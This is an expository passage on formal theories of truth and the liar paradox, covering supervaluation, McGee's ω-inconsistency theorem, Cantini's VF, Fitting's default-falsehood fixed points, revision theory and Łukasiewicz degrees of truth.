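Suppose T has extension E and anti-extension F. A filling is a set of sentences that contains everything in E and nothing in F. If T is true of the sentences in a filling and false of everything else, it has no gaps, so every sentence of the language is classically true or false. Under supervaluation, a sentence is true if it is true under every filling, false if it is false under every filling, and otherwise has no value.

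At stage 0, T is undefined for everything, so any set of sentences is a filling. T('L') is true under the fillings that contain the liar L, and "not T('L')" is true under the rest, so "T('L') or not T('L')" is true under every filling. L is equivalent to "not T('L')", so it is true under some fillings and false under others, and therefore has no value.

L never gets a value later, either. If L were true at a fixed point, T would hold of it there, so every filling would contain it, but L is false under any filling that contains it. If L were false at a fixed point, no filling would contain it, which would make it true under all of them.

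The jump is monotone, as Kripke's argument requires. Suppose (E′, F′) extends (E, F). Any filling of (E′, F′) contains all of E′ and nothing in F′, so it also contains all of E and nothing in F, which makes it a filling of (E, F). A sentence true under every filling of (E, F) is therefore true under every filling of (E′, F′), and the same goes for falsity. Because the jump is monotone, the stages grow until they reach a minimal fixed point, as they did under the strong Kleene scheme.

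We also have to check that at least one filling always exists, since otherwise every sentence would be both true and false for lack of a counterexample. If E and F don't overlap, E is itself a filling. No sentence is both true and false under E, so the next extension and anti-extension don't overlap either.

Supervaluation keeps every value that the strong Kleene scheme assigns, because a strong Kleene value never changes when we fill gaps.

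### What we gain

"Every sentence of the form 'A or not A' is true" is paradoxical under the strong Kleene scheme. Under supervaluation, all theorems of classical logic are true at stage 0, so T holds of them from stage 1. Kripke points out that we can then use the language's own truth predicate to state that every theorem of classical logic is true. "Every true sentence is true" and "the truth-teller or its negation" are also true.

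Suppose the dam agent reasons classically in a theory S that consists of Peano arithmetic, with induction for formulas that contain T, some facts about the dam, and "if T('A') then A" for every sentence A that doesn't contain T. All these axioms are true under every filling from stage 1, and classical proofs preserve truth under each filling. So T holds of all the theorems of S from stage 2, and the Global Reflection Principle for S, "everything S proves is true", is true in the minimal fixed point under supervaluation. It had no value in the minimal fixed point under the strong Kleene scheme, and it was false after closing off. By Gödel's second theorem, the agent still can't prove it.

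Supervaluation doesn't help with an ungrounded belief. If one of the agent's thousand beliefs is the truth-teller and the rest are true, "All my beliefs are true" still has no value, because some ways of filling the gaps count the truth-teller as true and others don't.

### Which fillings should count?

We can make more sentences true by admitting fewer fillings. The table lists four conditions, each stricter than the one before. For each condition, it gives a law that is true in the minimal fixed point and a sentence that still has no value there.

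| Which fillings count | True | Without a value |
|---|---|---|
| Any that contain the present extension | Every theorem of classical logic is true | "0 = 1" is not true |
| Those that also respect the present anti-extension | No sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes is true | No sentence is true together with its negation |
| Consistent ones, which never contain a sentence and its negation | No sentence is true together with its negation | Every sentence or its negation is true |
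| Maximal consistent ones | Every sentence or its negation is true | If every instance of a general claim is true, so is the claim |

The definition of a filling above matches the second row, Kripke's basic version. Dopico and Hayashi object to the first row's condition in *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (2024) because it never lets us call a sentence untrue. We can't even call "0 = 1" untrue, because it belongs to some of the fillings the condition admits.

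A set of sentences is maximal consistent if no contradiction follows from it, but one would follow if we added any further sentence. For every sentence, such a set contains either the sentence or its negation. Requiring fillings to be maximal consistent therefore settles the tautology-teller, "Either this sentence is true or its negation is true", at stage 0. It also settles Gupta's examples of the two speakers, even the variant where A's last two statements are a truth-teller and the claim that the truth-teller's negation is true. From stage 2, T holds of the truth-teller's equivalence with its own truth and of the law that no sentence is true together with its negation, so no maximal consistent filling contains both of A's last two statements. No filling contains any of A's three false statements either. So B is right that at most one thing A says is true, which matches intuition.

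But Kripke warns us to interpret "every sentence or its negation is true" with caution. No fixed point makes every sentence or its negation true, because T never holds of the liar or its negation. The law is true only because every admissible filling contains each sentence or its negation.

### True disjunctions without a true half

In ordinary logic, if "A or B" is true, then A is true or B is true. Under supervaluation, "L or not L" is true but neither L nor "not L" is. "Some" behaves the same way. The sentence

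for some x, either x = 0 and L, or x = 1 and not L

is true under every filling, but no number makes it true under all of them. So a reasoner who knows that T holds of an "or" sentence can't conclude that T holds of one of its halves, and may search forever for a true instance of a "some" sentence. This can't happen with claims about gates or numbers, because sentences without T always have a value.

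The truth value of an "or" sentence also no longer depends only on whether each half is true, false or without a value. "L or not L" is true, but "L or the truth-teller" has no value, because it is false under a filling that contains L and leaves out the truth-teller. The halves of both sentences lack values, so no table like the strong Kleene one could give both results.

Stern (2018), in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Without Supervaluations*, argues that this conflict is unavoidable. If a scheme makes all classical laws true, then some disjunctions of two gaps are true and others are gaps, so the values of a sentence's parts don't always determine its value. Stern sees merit on both sides. People have a strong intuition that either all of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false or not all of them are, even when neither half has a value. But working out a sentence's value from its parts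 is transparent, while supervaluation requires surveying every admissible interpretation of T, and there are uncountably many of those even for a short sentence about the liar.

### McGee's theorem

The table's last row leaves one desirable law without a value: if T holds of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, then it holds of "for every x, A(x)". In 1985 Vann McGee proved a theorem that rules out fixing this by admitting only fillings that also obey the law.

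The theorem is about ω-inconsistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves of each number separately that the number has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. This needn't lead to a contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of the separate results. But if a theory is ω-inconsistent, no interpretation over the natural numbers makes all its theorems true.

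McGee's theorem applies to any classical theory that contains basic arithmetic, allows us to infer T('A') from a theorem A, and proves three laws:

- **Consequence:** if T holds of A and of "if A then B", it holds of B.
- **Consistency:** T never holds of both A and "not A".
- **Generalisation:** if T holds of every instance of "for every x, A(x)", it holds of that sentence.

Every such theory is ω-inconsistent. To prove this, we use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence M equivalent to "some sentence in the series M, T('M'), T('T('M')'), … is not true".

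1. Suppose not M. Then every sentence in the series is true.
2. Each sentence after M in the series attributes truth to the one before it. So T holds of every instance of "every sentence in the series is true", and by generalisation T holds of that sentence itself.
3. The theory proves that this sentence implies "not M", so T holds of the implication. By consequence, T('not M').
4. But M is in the series, so T('M') by line 1. This violates consistency, so our supposition was wrong, and we have proved M.
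5. From M we can infer T('M'), then T('T('M')'), and so on. The theory therefore proves of each sentence in the series that it is true.
6. It also proves M, and therefore that some sentence in the series is not true.

Suppose we admit only maximal consistent fillings that obey generalisation. M is then true under every filling from stage 1, by the reasoning in lines 1 to 4. T('M') is true from stage 2, T('T('M')') from stage 3, and so on. By stage ω, the extension of T contains the whole series. Any admissible filling would have to contain the series too, so by generalisation it would also contain "every sentence in the series is true". It would then contain both M and "not M". So no admissible filling is left at stage ω, and the construction collapses.

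Maximal consistency alone doesn't cause this problem. A contradiction follows from finitely many sentences, so if one appeared at a limit stage, it would already have appeared at some earlier stage. But infinitely many sentences can together violate generalisation even if no finite subset does. Kripke had noted in a 1975 footnote that Harvey Friedman's version of the liar limits how many conditions we can add.

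T satisfies the generalisation law at every fixed point, because if A(0), A(1) and so on are all true under every filling, then so is "for every x, A(x)". The law is therefore true when stated from outside the fixed point, but T doesn't hold of it, because the law itself isn't true under every filling.

### Cantini's theory VF

The logician Andrea Cantini published axioms for supervaluational truth in 1990. His theory, VF, describes from outside the fixed points we get from consistent fillings, much as KF describes strong Kleene fixed points. It shares KF's classical logic, its induction for formulas that contain T and its axiom about equations. As Dopico and Hayashi present them, the other main axioms about truth are as follows, for all sentences A and B:

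- T holds of every axiom of Peano arithmetic, including the new cases of induction.
- T obeys consequence and generalisation.
- If T('A') then T('T('A')').
- If T('not T('A')') then T('not A').
- T holds of "T('A') and T('not A') are never both the case".
- If T('A') then A.

Unlike KF, VF has no axiom that takes us from T('A or B') to "T('A') or T('B')".

VF proves all three of McGee's laws, but it isn't ω-inconsistent, because it doesn't let us infer T('A') from every theorem A. If T('L') held, L would follow by the last axiom, but L is equivalent to "not T('L')". VF therefore proves "not T('L')", and hence L. So VF, like KF, refutes its own Global Reflection Principle. The dam agent avoided this result only because it restricted "if T('A') then A" to sentences without T.

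VF is much stronger than KF in arithmetic. Cantini showed that VF proves the same arithmetical sentences as ID₁, which adds to Peano arithmetic a predicate for the minimal fixed point of each monotone operation of a certain simple kind. The strong Kleene jump is such an operation, so ID₁ can define Kripke's original minimal fixed point and prove facts about it. VF's strength therefore goes far beyond Γ₀, the ordinal that Feferman and others identified as the limit of predicative mathematics. Predicative mathematics avoids defining a set in terms of a collection that already includes it. Dopico and Hayashi call VF by far the strongest theory that could count as an axiomatisation of any of Kripke's constructions.

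They also supply axioms for the other kinds of filling and compare their strength.

| Theory | Fillings it describes | Matches in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| VF⁻ | Those that respect the present interpretation | ID₁ |
| VF | Consistent ones | ID₁ |
| VFM | Maximal consistent ones | KF |
| VFM with Feferman's schematic rule | Maximal consistent ones | KF with the same rule |

Requiring maximal consistency makes more sentences true but the theory of truth weaker. In a maximal consistent fixed point, T holds of "every sentence or its negation is true", but it holds of neither L nor "not L". The quoted sentence is therefore false as a description of T, so a theory of such fixed points can't include "if T('A') then A" for every A. Dopico and Hayashi get the strength of VF⁻ from a proof by Friedman and Michael Sheard, which uses that axiom together with consequence, generalisation and the truth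 of Peano arithmetic's axioms, but no axiom about the consistency of truth. Another theory, VFW, drops the law that every sentence or its negation is true and adds a rule for inferring A from a proof of T('A'). It is stronger than VFM but weaker than VF.

None of these theories identifies the supervaluational fixed points exactly. Over the natural numbers, the interpretations of T that satisfy KF are exactly the strong Kleene fixed points, but the axioms of VF also hold of interpretations that are not supervaluational fixed points, including one that comes from revising T repeatedly. According to *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (Dopico, Nicolai and Stern, 2025), no choice of classical axioms could avoid this, because being a supervaluational fixed point is a more complex property than satisfying such axioms. To check whether a set is a supervaluational fixed point, we have to consider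 all its fillings.

### Stern's intermediate scheme

In a 2018 paper, Stern tries to keep the classical laws without surveying all the fillings. In his scheme, a sentence A is true if Peano arithmetic, with induction for T, proves "if B then A" for some sentence B that is true under the strong Kleene rules. For example, "L or not L" is true because it follows from "0 = 0". A disjunction can still be true when neither half is, but only if it provably follows from such a B.

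Stern claimed that this scheme has the same minimal fixed point as supervaluation, and that a new theory, IT, describes its fixed points exactly. In the 2025 paper, Stern, Pablo Dopico and Carlo Nicolai show that both claims are false.

The counterexample uses a separate truth-teller τ(n) for each number n, and an ordering of the numbers of length ε₀. Let I(α) be the sentence "if τ holds at a position whenever it holds at all earlier ones, then it holds at every position below α". Peano arithmetic proves I(α) for each α below ε₀, so all of these sentences are true in Stern's scheme. I(ε₀) follows from them if we can infer a generalisation from all of its instances. Supervaluation makes I(ε₀) true, because the ordering has no endless descent and so induction along it works under every filling. But Dopico and colleagues prove that I(ε₀) isn't true in the minimal fixed point of Stern's scheme.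 Finite proofs in Peano arithmetic can't reach ε₀, and no strong Kleene truth available at that fixed point makes I(ε₀) provable. With liars in place of truth-tellers, the problem affects every consistent fixed point of the scheme.

T can therefore hold of every instance of a general claim without holding of the claim itself. This seems to me a worse defect than a true disjunction with no true disjunct, because we wanted a truth predicate mainly to make general claims.

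Dopico and colleagues also study a different jump, which Stern had thought led to the same fixed points. Given a set of sentences already accepted as true, it applies the strong Kleene rules once and then adds everything provable from any one of the results. This jump does let us infer a generalisation from all its instances. If we start with no sentences, it leads to the same minimal fixed point as the fillings that respect the present interpretation, so we can build that fixed point without considering any fillings.

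The drawback of the new jump is that it keeps every sentence we start with, because the rules produce "A and A" from A, and A follows from "A and A". If we start with "τ(1) or τ(2)", the disjunction stays in the fixed point, although neither half is true and nothing supports it. Supervaluation would rule out this starting point, because some fillings contain neither truth-teller. Some fixed points of the new jump even contain T('A') without A, so Dopico and colleagues add rules to prevent this.

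They then provide a theory for each jump that describes its fixed points exactly, as KF does for strong Kleene. IT describes those fixed points of the improved jump whose members are all classically true when T holds of exactly the sentences in the fixed point. IT is still as strong as ID₁. The exact strength of several other theories remains open.

### Recovering the true half in intuitionistic logic

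If classical laws prevent truth from distributing over "or", we could use a logic with fewer of them. In intuitionistic logic, a proof of "A or B" from no assumptions always yields a proof of A or a proof of B. In *Supervaluations, truth, and intutionistic logic*, Dopico (2025) investigates whether supervaluation inherits this property.

Each filling is now a structure of many points, and each point has its own interpretation of T. At later points, T may hold of more sentences but never of fewer. "If A then B" is true at a point if B is true wherever A is, both at that point and at all later ones. In Dopico's basic scheme, a sentence is true if it is true at every point, in any structure, where T has the present extension. This makes all intuitionistic laws true, including "if L then L". But T can still hold of a disjunction without holding of either half.

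A second scheme solves this problem by evaluating "and", "or" and "some" from their parts, as the strong Kleene scheme does. It uses all larger structures only to evaluate atomic sentences, "if" and "every". Dopico proves that if "A or B" is true at a fixed point of this scheme, then one of its halves is true there. The proof uses a structure with a single point, where T holds of exactly the sentences in the fixed point. "A or B" is true at this point, so one half, say A, is too. Every structure that has a point with at least this extension of T contains a copy of the single point, and sentences stay true as structures grow. So A is true in all of these structures, and therefore at the fixed point. The same argument shows that every true "some" sentence has a true instance.

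According to Dopico, the resulting theory is as strong as the intuitionistic version of ID₁. Volker Halbach conjectured in 2000 that theories in which truth follows the structure of sentences never exceed the limits of predicative mathematics. KF and VF both fit this conjecture, since KF stays within the limits and VF exceeds them but gives up the law for "or". Dopico suggests that the intuitionistic theory might refute the conjecture, but leaves the philosophical consequences to later work.

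Under the second scheme, "the liar is true or it is not" has no truth value, just as under the strong Kleene scheme. It could be true only if one of its halves were true, and either half would bring back the contradiction.

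## What do default falsehood and repeated revision settle that Kripke left open?

Under supervaluation, "the truth-teller or its negation" is true, but the truth-teller itself still has no value. Nothing except the truth-teller itself could support it, so perhaps we should count it as false, a simple approach that Fitting (1994) investigates in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*. The revision theory of truth drops truth-value gaps. It starts from any guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly corrects that guess.

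### False unless something else supports it

If a railway timetable shows no train at 3:07, passengers conclude that there isn't one. Fitting applies a similar default to truth, but we can't call every ungrounded sentence false. The liar is the sentence "the liar is not true", so if it were false, it would also be true.

Fitting therefore separates plain uses of T from negated ones. We first rewrite every sentence so that "not" stands only directly in front of atomic formulas. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B". Then we proceed as follows:

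1. Guess an interpretation of T, possibly with gaps, and use it only to evaluate formulas of the form "not T(x)". Keep these values fixed.
2. Wherever T appears without "not", start by making it false of everything.
3. Evaluate all sentences, use the results to reinterpret the plain uses of T, and repeat until nothing changes. Values only ever move away from falsehood, so the process stops.
4. Compare the outcome with the guess. If they agree, we have one of Fitting's fixed points.

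The truth-teller uses T without "not", so it starts out false and stays false through every repetition, whatever we guess. The liar is "not T('L')", so its value depends on the guess. If we guess that it is true, it comes out false, and vice versa. Its value matches the guess only if we guess that it is neither true nor false.

Fitting proves that all these fixed points are also fixed points of Kripke's jump. T is therefore transparent, and every grounded sentence keeps its value. Here the truth-teller is false and T holds of its negation. Closing off Kripke's minimal fixed point also makes the truth-teller false, but T then doesn't hold of its negation.

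Two sentences that attribute truth to each other are both false in Fitting's fixed points. Two sentences that deny each other's truth are harder, because we have no basis for choosing which should be false. If we start by guessing that no sentence has a truth value and use each outcome as the next guess, we reach the smallest of Fitting's fixed points, where neither sentence has a value. Fitting's definitions also allow a fixed point where one of the two is true and the other false, although he states that there is none. Suppose we guess that the first is true and the second false. Then the first sentence, "the second is not true", comes out true, and the second, "the first is not true", comes out false, as guessed.

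### Four rules of a logic program

The method comes from logic programming, a branch of AI in which a program is a list of rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Take these four:

- p if p
- q if not q
- r if not s
- s if not r

Here p behaves like the truth-teller, q like the liar, and r and s like two sentences that deny each other's truth. Logic programmers have several ways to decide which of the four statements are true.

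The Kripke–Kleene semantics works like Kripke's minimal fixed point. All statements start out undefined. A statement becomes true if the condition of one of its rules is true, and false if the conditions of all its rules are false. In this program every condition starts out undefined, so all four statements stay undefined.

The well-founded semantics makes every statement in an unfounded set false by default. A set is unfounded if every rule for each of its members has a condition that is already false or that requires some member of the set to be true. No member of such a set could be the first to become true. The set containing only p is unfounded, because the only rule for p requires p. The rule for q requires q not to be true, so q isn't in any unfounded set. Neither are r and s, so only p becomes false. The definition uses sets because rules like "a if b" and "b if a" make a and b unfounded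 together, though neither is unfounded alone.

A stable model has no gaps. To find one, we guess which statements are true, delete every rule whose condition denies one of them, and delete the remaining "not" conditions because our guess satisfies them. The guess is a stable model if exactly the statements we guessed follow from the rules that are left. If we guess that q is true, we delete its rule, and q no longer follows. If we guess that it isn't, its rule becomes simply "q", and q follows. The full program therefore has no stable model. Without the rule for q, it has two. If we guess r alone, for example, we delete the rule for s, the rule for r becomes "r", and "p if p" produces nothing, so only r follows.

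| Semantics | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke–Kleene | – | – | – | – |
| Well-founded | False | – | – | – |
| Stable, all four rules | No model | No model | No model | No model |
| Stable, without the rule for q: first model | False | (no rule) | True | False |
| Stable, without the rule for q: second model | False | (no rule) | False | True |

A single liar thus prevents the whole program from having a stable model, even though r and s have nothing to do with q. Programmers can use this to rule out unwanted models. If we replace the rule for q with "q if r and not q", q behaves like a liar only when r is true. This eliminates the model containing r and leaves the one containing s.

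Fitting credits stable models to Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, and independently to Kit Fine. Fitting's own version allows gaps, so a liar sentence doesn't prevent other sentences from having truth values. If our four statements were sentences about one another's truth, Kripke's fixed points would give them nine combinations of values, with three possibilities for p and three for the pair r and s. Fitting's fixed points keep only the three combinations in which p is false. The smallest matches the well-founded semantics, and the other two match the stable models except that they leave q with a gap.

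### Is falsehood an arbitrary default?

Fitting considers the view that the truth-teller is false plausible enough to study, but he doesn't argue that it is correct. He points out that the mathematics would be essentially the same if we preferred truth instead. The mathematics therefore gives us no reason to prefer falsehood.

The results of default falsehood depend on how a sentence is worded, even if we justify it by saying that a truth needs something to make it true and a claim without support fails. In Kripke's fixed points, "this sentence is not false" can be true, false or without a value, just like the truth-teller, "this sentence is true." In Fitting's fixed points, the truth-teller is false, but "this sentence is not false" is always true. Its negation amounts to the claim that the negation itself is true, so the negation is a truth-teller and false by default.

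A defender can say that the default applies to attributions of truth, not to whole sentences. We reject any attribution of truth that is supported only by itself, and in the second sentence, that is the attribution of truth to the negation. This policy is consistent, but it isn't obviously how truth works. Passengers can assume that an unlisted train doesn't run because the railway means the timetable to be complete. We have no comparable reason to treat every unsupported attribution of truth as false.

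### Guess, recompute and repeat

Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently devised the revision theory, and each published it in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), the classic account is a 1993 book by Gupta and Nuel Belnap.

We choose any set of sentences as the extension of T and make T false of everything else, so every sentence is classically true or false. The true sentences become the next extension, and we repeat. This is the jump without gaps, so a sentence can go from true to false. Kripke introduced gaps to prevent this, but revision theorists allow it and look for sentences whose truth values eventually stop changing.

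The table shows the truth value of each sentence at the first few stages.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liar, if we guess that it is untrue | True | False | True | False |
| The liar, if we guess that it is true | False | True | False | True |
| The truth-teller, if we guess that it is untrue | False | False | False | False |
| The truth-teller, if we guess that it is true | True | True | True | True |
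| "The liar is true or it is not", whatever we guess | True | True | True | True |

A sentence is stably true if, from some stage on, it is always true. Under the theory, we accept a sentence only if it is stably true whatever we guess at the start. We therefore accept "the liar is true or it is not". The truth-teller keeps whatever value we first guess, so we accept neither it nor its negation.

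Revision can also imitate the reasoning we use for sentences about one another. The encyclopedia gives this example:

- X: Y is true or Z is true.
- Y: X is true.
- Z: X is not true.

At stage 0, T either holds of X or doesn't, so exactly one of Y and Z is true. At stage 1, T holds of whichever of them was true, which makes X true. At stage 2, Y is therefore true and Z is false, and none of the three changes after that. In Kripke's minimal fixed point, all three lack a value.

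The revision theory agrees with the minimal fixed point on every grounded sentence. At Kripke's stage 0, T is undefined for everything, so any classical guess fills its gaps. Filling gaps never changes the value of a sentence that already has one, so the revised T at stage 1 fills the gaps in Kripke's T at stage 1, and so on. The same argument shows that every sentence true in the minimal fixed point of Kripke's basic version of supervaluation is also true under the revision theory.

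### The dispute over limit stages

Some claims become true only after infinitely many revisions. Suppose our starting guess counts none of the sentences in the series "0 = 0", T('0 = 0') and so on as true. Then "every sentence in the series is true" becomes true only at stage ω, as in Kripke's construction. Bruni (2015), in *Some remarks on the finite theory of revision*, studies a version that allows any finite number of revisions but not infinitely many. This version needs no rule for limit stages, but from that starting guess it never makes the claim about the whole series true.

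Everyone agrees that, at a limit stage, T should hold of the sentences that have been stably true up to then and be false of those that have been stably false. They disagree about the rest, such as the liar:

- Gupta's 1982 rule returns each of them to its status in the original guess.
- Herzberger's rule makes T false of all of them.
- Gupta and Belnap's 1993 rule allows any choice, and endorses only what is stably true under every choice.
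- Aladdin Yaqūb's 1993 rule makes the choices at some limit stages depend on those at others.

These rules can produce different verdicts. Suppose a language contains two liars that don't mention each other. Under Herzberger's rule, T is false of both at ω and at every later limit stage, and they alternate together in between, so from ω on they always have the same truth value. "The first liar is true if and only if the second is" is therefore stably true whatever our initial guess, although nothing connects the two. Yaqūb calls results like this artifacts. Under Gupta and Belnap's rule, the sentence isn't stably true in every sequence, because the liars can be given different values at limit stages. But the rule still allows sequences in which their values match forever, and Yaqūb designed his rule to exclude those.

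Free choice at limit stages can also make laws of truth fail. After an ordinary revision, T holds of exactly one of A and "not A". At a limit stage, we may let T hold of both the liar and its negation, or of neither. So the law "T('not A') if and only if not T('A')" can fail at limit stages, however late they occur. In a second version of their theory, Gupta and Belnap ignore disturbances that last only finitely many stages after a limit. This law is then valid, as are the laws for "and" and "or".

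The second version has a drawback, shown by McGee's sentence M: "some sentence in the series M, T('M'), T('T('M')'), … is not true". M is true at every finite stage after the first. At stage ω, T holds of the whole series, so M is false, but it is true again at ω + 1. Since the second version disregards such brief interruptions, it yields M. It also yields, for each sentence in the series, that the sentence is true, so it is ω-inconsistent. The first version yields neither M nor its negation. Gupta and Belnap don't commit to either version.

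### Which sentences does each method settle?

The table compares the two methods with Kripke's minimal fixed point and with the largest intrinsic one, both under the strong Kleene scheme. A dash means the sentence has no value.

| Sentence | Minimal fixed point | Largest intrinsic fixed point | Fitting's smallest fixed point | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liar | – | – | – | Never settles |
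| The truth-teller | – | – | False | Depends on the guess |
| The truth-teller or its negation | – | – | True | True |
| The tautology-teller | – | True | – | True |
| The liar is true or it is not | – | – | – | True |
| B's last remark, in Gupta's example | – | True | – | True |
| B's last remark, in Gupta's variant | – | – | True | True |

The tautology-teller, "Either this sentence is true or its negation is true", isn't true in any of Fitting's fixed points, because its truth would have to depend on itself.

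In both versions of Gupta's example, A's last two statements conflict, and B says that at most one thing A says is true. In the variant, one of those two statements is the truth-teller. Default falsehood settles the case by making the truth-teller false, although B would be right whether it was true or false. Revision handles both versions because, after at most one revision, exactly one of A's last two statements is true at every ordinary stage.

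Gupta and Belnap also object that truth can behave non-classically in Kripke's minimal fixed point even when the language has no circular reference. The sentence "everything is either true or not true" has no truth value in that fixed point, because one of its instances is about the sentence itself. Revision makes the sentence true at every stage.

Settling more sentences can make the truths harder to identify. The set of grounded truths is as complex as any Π¹₁ set, and default falsehood makes the set of truths more complex than that. Suppose a program generates a tree, and each node has a sentence stating that the sentences of all nodes directly below it are true. If the tree has no endless branch, the top node's sentence is grounded and true. If the tree has an endless branch, every node with an endless branch below it has another such node directly below it, so the sentences of these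 nodes form an unfounded set. They have no value in Kripke's minimal fixed point, but they are false in all of Fitting's fixed points.

In Fitting's fixed points, the negation of the top node's sentence is therefore true exactly when the tree has an endless branch. Having no endless branch is a Π¹₁ property of trees, but having one isn't. So the truths in any of Fitting's fixed points can't form a Π¹₁ set, which makes them harder to identify than the grounded truths, which do form one.

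Revision can be more complex still. Gupta and Belnap apply it to circular definitions in general. Philip Kremer proved that the set of sentences their systems endorse can be as complex as any Π¹₂ set, and Aldo Antonelli showed that it is never more complex. Membership in a Π¹₂ set is defined by a condition of the form "for every set of numbers there is a set of numbers such that ...". For the truth predicate itself, the 2015 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists as open the complexity of the set of sentences that the theory endorses under every interpretation of the rest of the language.

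### A concept without a fixed extension

Because the liar alternates forever between true and false in the revision theory, the theory gives no single answer about which sentences "true" applies to. Critics object that it therefore gives "true" no interpretation. Jiang (2025), in *Truth and Dependence*, a master's thesis from Amsterdam, adds that the theory is a strange account even of ordinary sentences, since we call "grass is green" true without repeatedly revising our verdict.

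Gupta and Belnap reply that the meaning of "true" is the rule of revision, not a set of sentences. They regard the T-schema as a circular definition in which "if and only if" connects one stage with the next, so T will hold of A at the next stage if and only if A is true at the current one. On this reading, the liar's instance produces alternation but no contradiction, whereas it is false at every stage if read as an ordinary classical biconditional. They add that the facts about everything other than truth determine the rule completely, while Kripke's construction allows several fixed points for the same facts. Yaqūb agrees that truth is circular but concludes that it depends on an initial guess as well as on the facts.

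Jiang's complaint about "grass is green" isn't very damaging. The sentence has its value at stage 0, and later revisions can't change it, so we lose nothing by stopping. A more serious problem is that T doesn't express the theory's own standard, which is that a sentence be stably true whatever we guess at the start. After every ordinary revision, T holds of either the liar or its negation, but neither meets that standard. We need a metalanguage to say that a sentence meets it, just as we did to describe Kripke's gaps.

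### Counting the consistent assignments

Jiang proposes counting consistent assignments instead of using stages and gaps. We take a sentence and every sentence it depends on, directly or indirectly, and try every way of assigning them true or false. An assignment is consistent if recomputing the sentences' values from it gives the same assignment.

- If there is no consistent assignment, the sentence is paradoxical. The liar is an example.
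- If there are several, it is hypodoxical, like the truth-teller.
- If there is exactly one, and the same goes for every sentence it depends on, then it has the value that this assignment gives it.

People solve logic puzzles the same way. Suppose two islanders live on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The first says that exactly one of them is a knight, and the second says that they are both knights or both knaves. The only consistent possibility of the four is that the first is a knight and the second a knave.

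Revision can fail to settle sentences that have only one consistent assignment of truth values. In a simplified version of Jiang's example, Ann says that her statement and Ben's are either both true or both untrue, and Ben says that Ann's is true. The only consistent assignment makes both true, which is also their value in the largest intrinsic fixed point. But if we start by guessing that neither is true, Ann's is true and Ben's is false at stage 0, Ann's is false and Ben's is true at stage 1, and both are false at stage 2, and then the cycle repeats. Only the guess that both are true avoids this. Jiang compares revision to Newton's method for solving equations, which may miss a solution unless it starts close enough.

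Jiang shows that revision theorists can't also accept sentences that settle from exactly one initial guess. If we add a truth-teller to Ann and Ben's language, Ann's statement settles from two guesses, one for each value of the truth-teller, so an unrelated sentence would change its status. Jiang's own method avoids this by considering only the sentences that a given sentence depends on.

The requirement about those other sentences is needed because some sentences seem to decide the truth-teller's value. "If this sentence is true, so is the truth-teller" has only one consistent assignment, in which both it and the truth-teller are true. "The truth-teller is true and this sentence is not" also has only one, in which both are false. Either sentence has a consistent assignment with the truth-teller, but the three together have none. Jiang concludes that the truth-teller is paradoxical in a weak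 sense, and proves a similar result for every hypodoxical sentence.

Jiang rejects the stronger argument that two sentences denying each other's truth must be paradoxical because their symmetry requires them to have the same truth value. The equations x = −y and y = −x are just as symmetrical, but x and y don't have to be equal. For example, x can be 3 and y can be −3, or the reverse.

Jiang's method also classifies as paradoxical some sentences that Kripke's makes true. One is "0 = 0 or the liar", which has a true first half but no consistent assignment because it depends on the liar. "The liar is true or it is not" also counts as paradoxical, as does any long conjunction of logical laws that includes it. Jiang defends this caution about sentences that involve the liar, but also offers a variant that accepts any sentence classically equivalent to one already classified as true, including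 both of these disjunctions. Jiang works out the theory for a language with infinitely long conjunctions but no quantifiers, and only sketches how to extend it to a language like arithmetic.

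## Can degrees of truth or probabilities take the place of gaps?

The liar has no consistent truth value if every sentence must be true or false, but it has one if truth comes in degrees. Let 1 stand for complete truth and 0 for complete falsehood, and let the value of "not A" be 1 minus the value of A. If T('L') has the same value as the liar L, that value must equal 1 minus itself, so it is ½. This ½ is one of infinitely many degrees of truth, and we use it to calculate the values of compound sentences, whereas in Field's construction it was only a label for a gap.

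### Łukasiewicz's rules

The rules come from Jan Łukasiewicz, who also supplied the version of the liar paradox that Tarski used. In the table, a and b are the values of A and B.

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| if A then B | 1 if a is no higher than b, otherwise 1 − a + b |
| A and B (weak) | The lower of a and b |
| A or B (weak) | The higher of a and b |
| A and B (strong) | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
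| A or B (strong) | a + b, or 1 if that is more than 1 |
| for every x, A(x) | The highest number that no instance falls below |
| for some x, A(x) | The lowest number that no instance exceeds |

The strong "and" adds the shortfalls of the two sentences it joins. If A falls short of 1 by 0.2 and B by 0.3, then "A and B" falls short by 0.5 in the strong sense but only by 0.3 in the weak sense. So if A is partly true, "A and A" has a lower value than A in the strong sense.

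If T('A') always has the same value as A, every instance of the T-schema has value 1, and so does "if A then A". "The liar or its negation" has value ½ with the weak "or" and 1 with the strong one. The Curry sentence K, "if T('K') then 0 = 1", has value ½ here, whereas its value never settled in Field's construction. The truth-teller can have any value from 0 to 1, so degrees don't determine its value.

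The three values 0, ½ and 1 aren't enough for this. Let S be equivalent to "not (S or S)", with the strong "or". If S has value 0, the right-hand side has value 1, and if S has value ½ or 1, the right-hand side has value 0. The only consistent value is ⅓. With three copies of S on the right, it would be ¼, with four copies ⅕, and so on, so no finite list of values is enough.

### Why finite sets of sentences have consistent values

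If a sentence depends only on itself, every guess s at its value leads to a recomputed value g(s), and we want a guess for which g(s) = s. Łukasiewicz's connectives are continuous, meaning that small changes in the parts produce only small changes in the whole, so the graph of g is an unbroken curve. Since all values lie between 0 and 1, the curve is on or above the diagonal line where g(s) = s when s = 0, and on or below it when s = 1. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

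For n sentences that depend on one another, a guess at their values is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in an n-dimensional cube. Recomputing the values maps the cube to itself. If this map is continuous, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is a consistent assignment. An extension of the theorem covers infinitely many sentences, as long as each depends on only finitely many others through the connectives.

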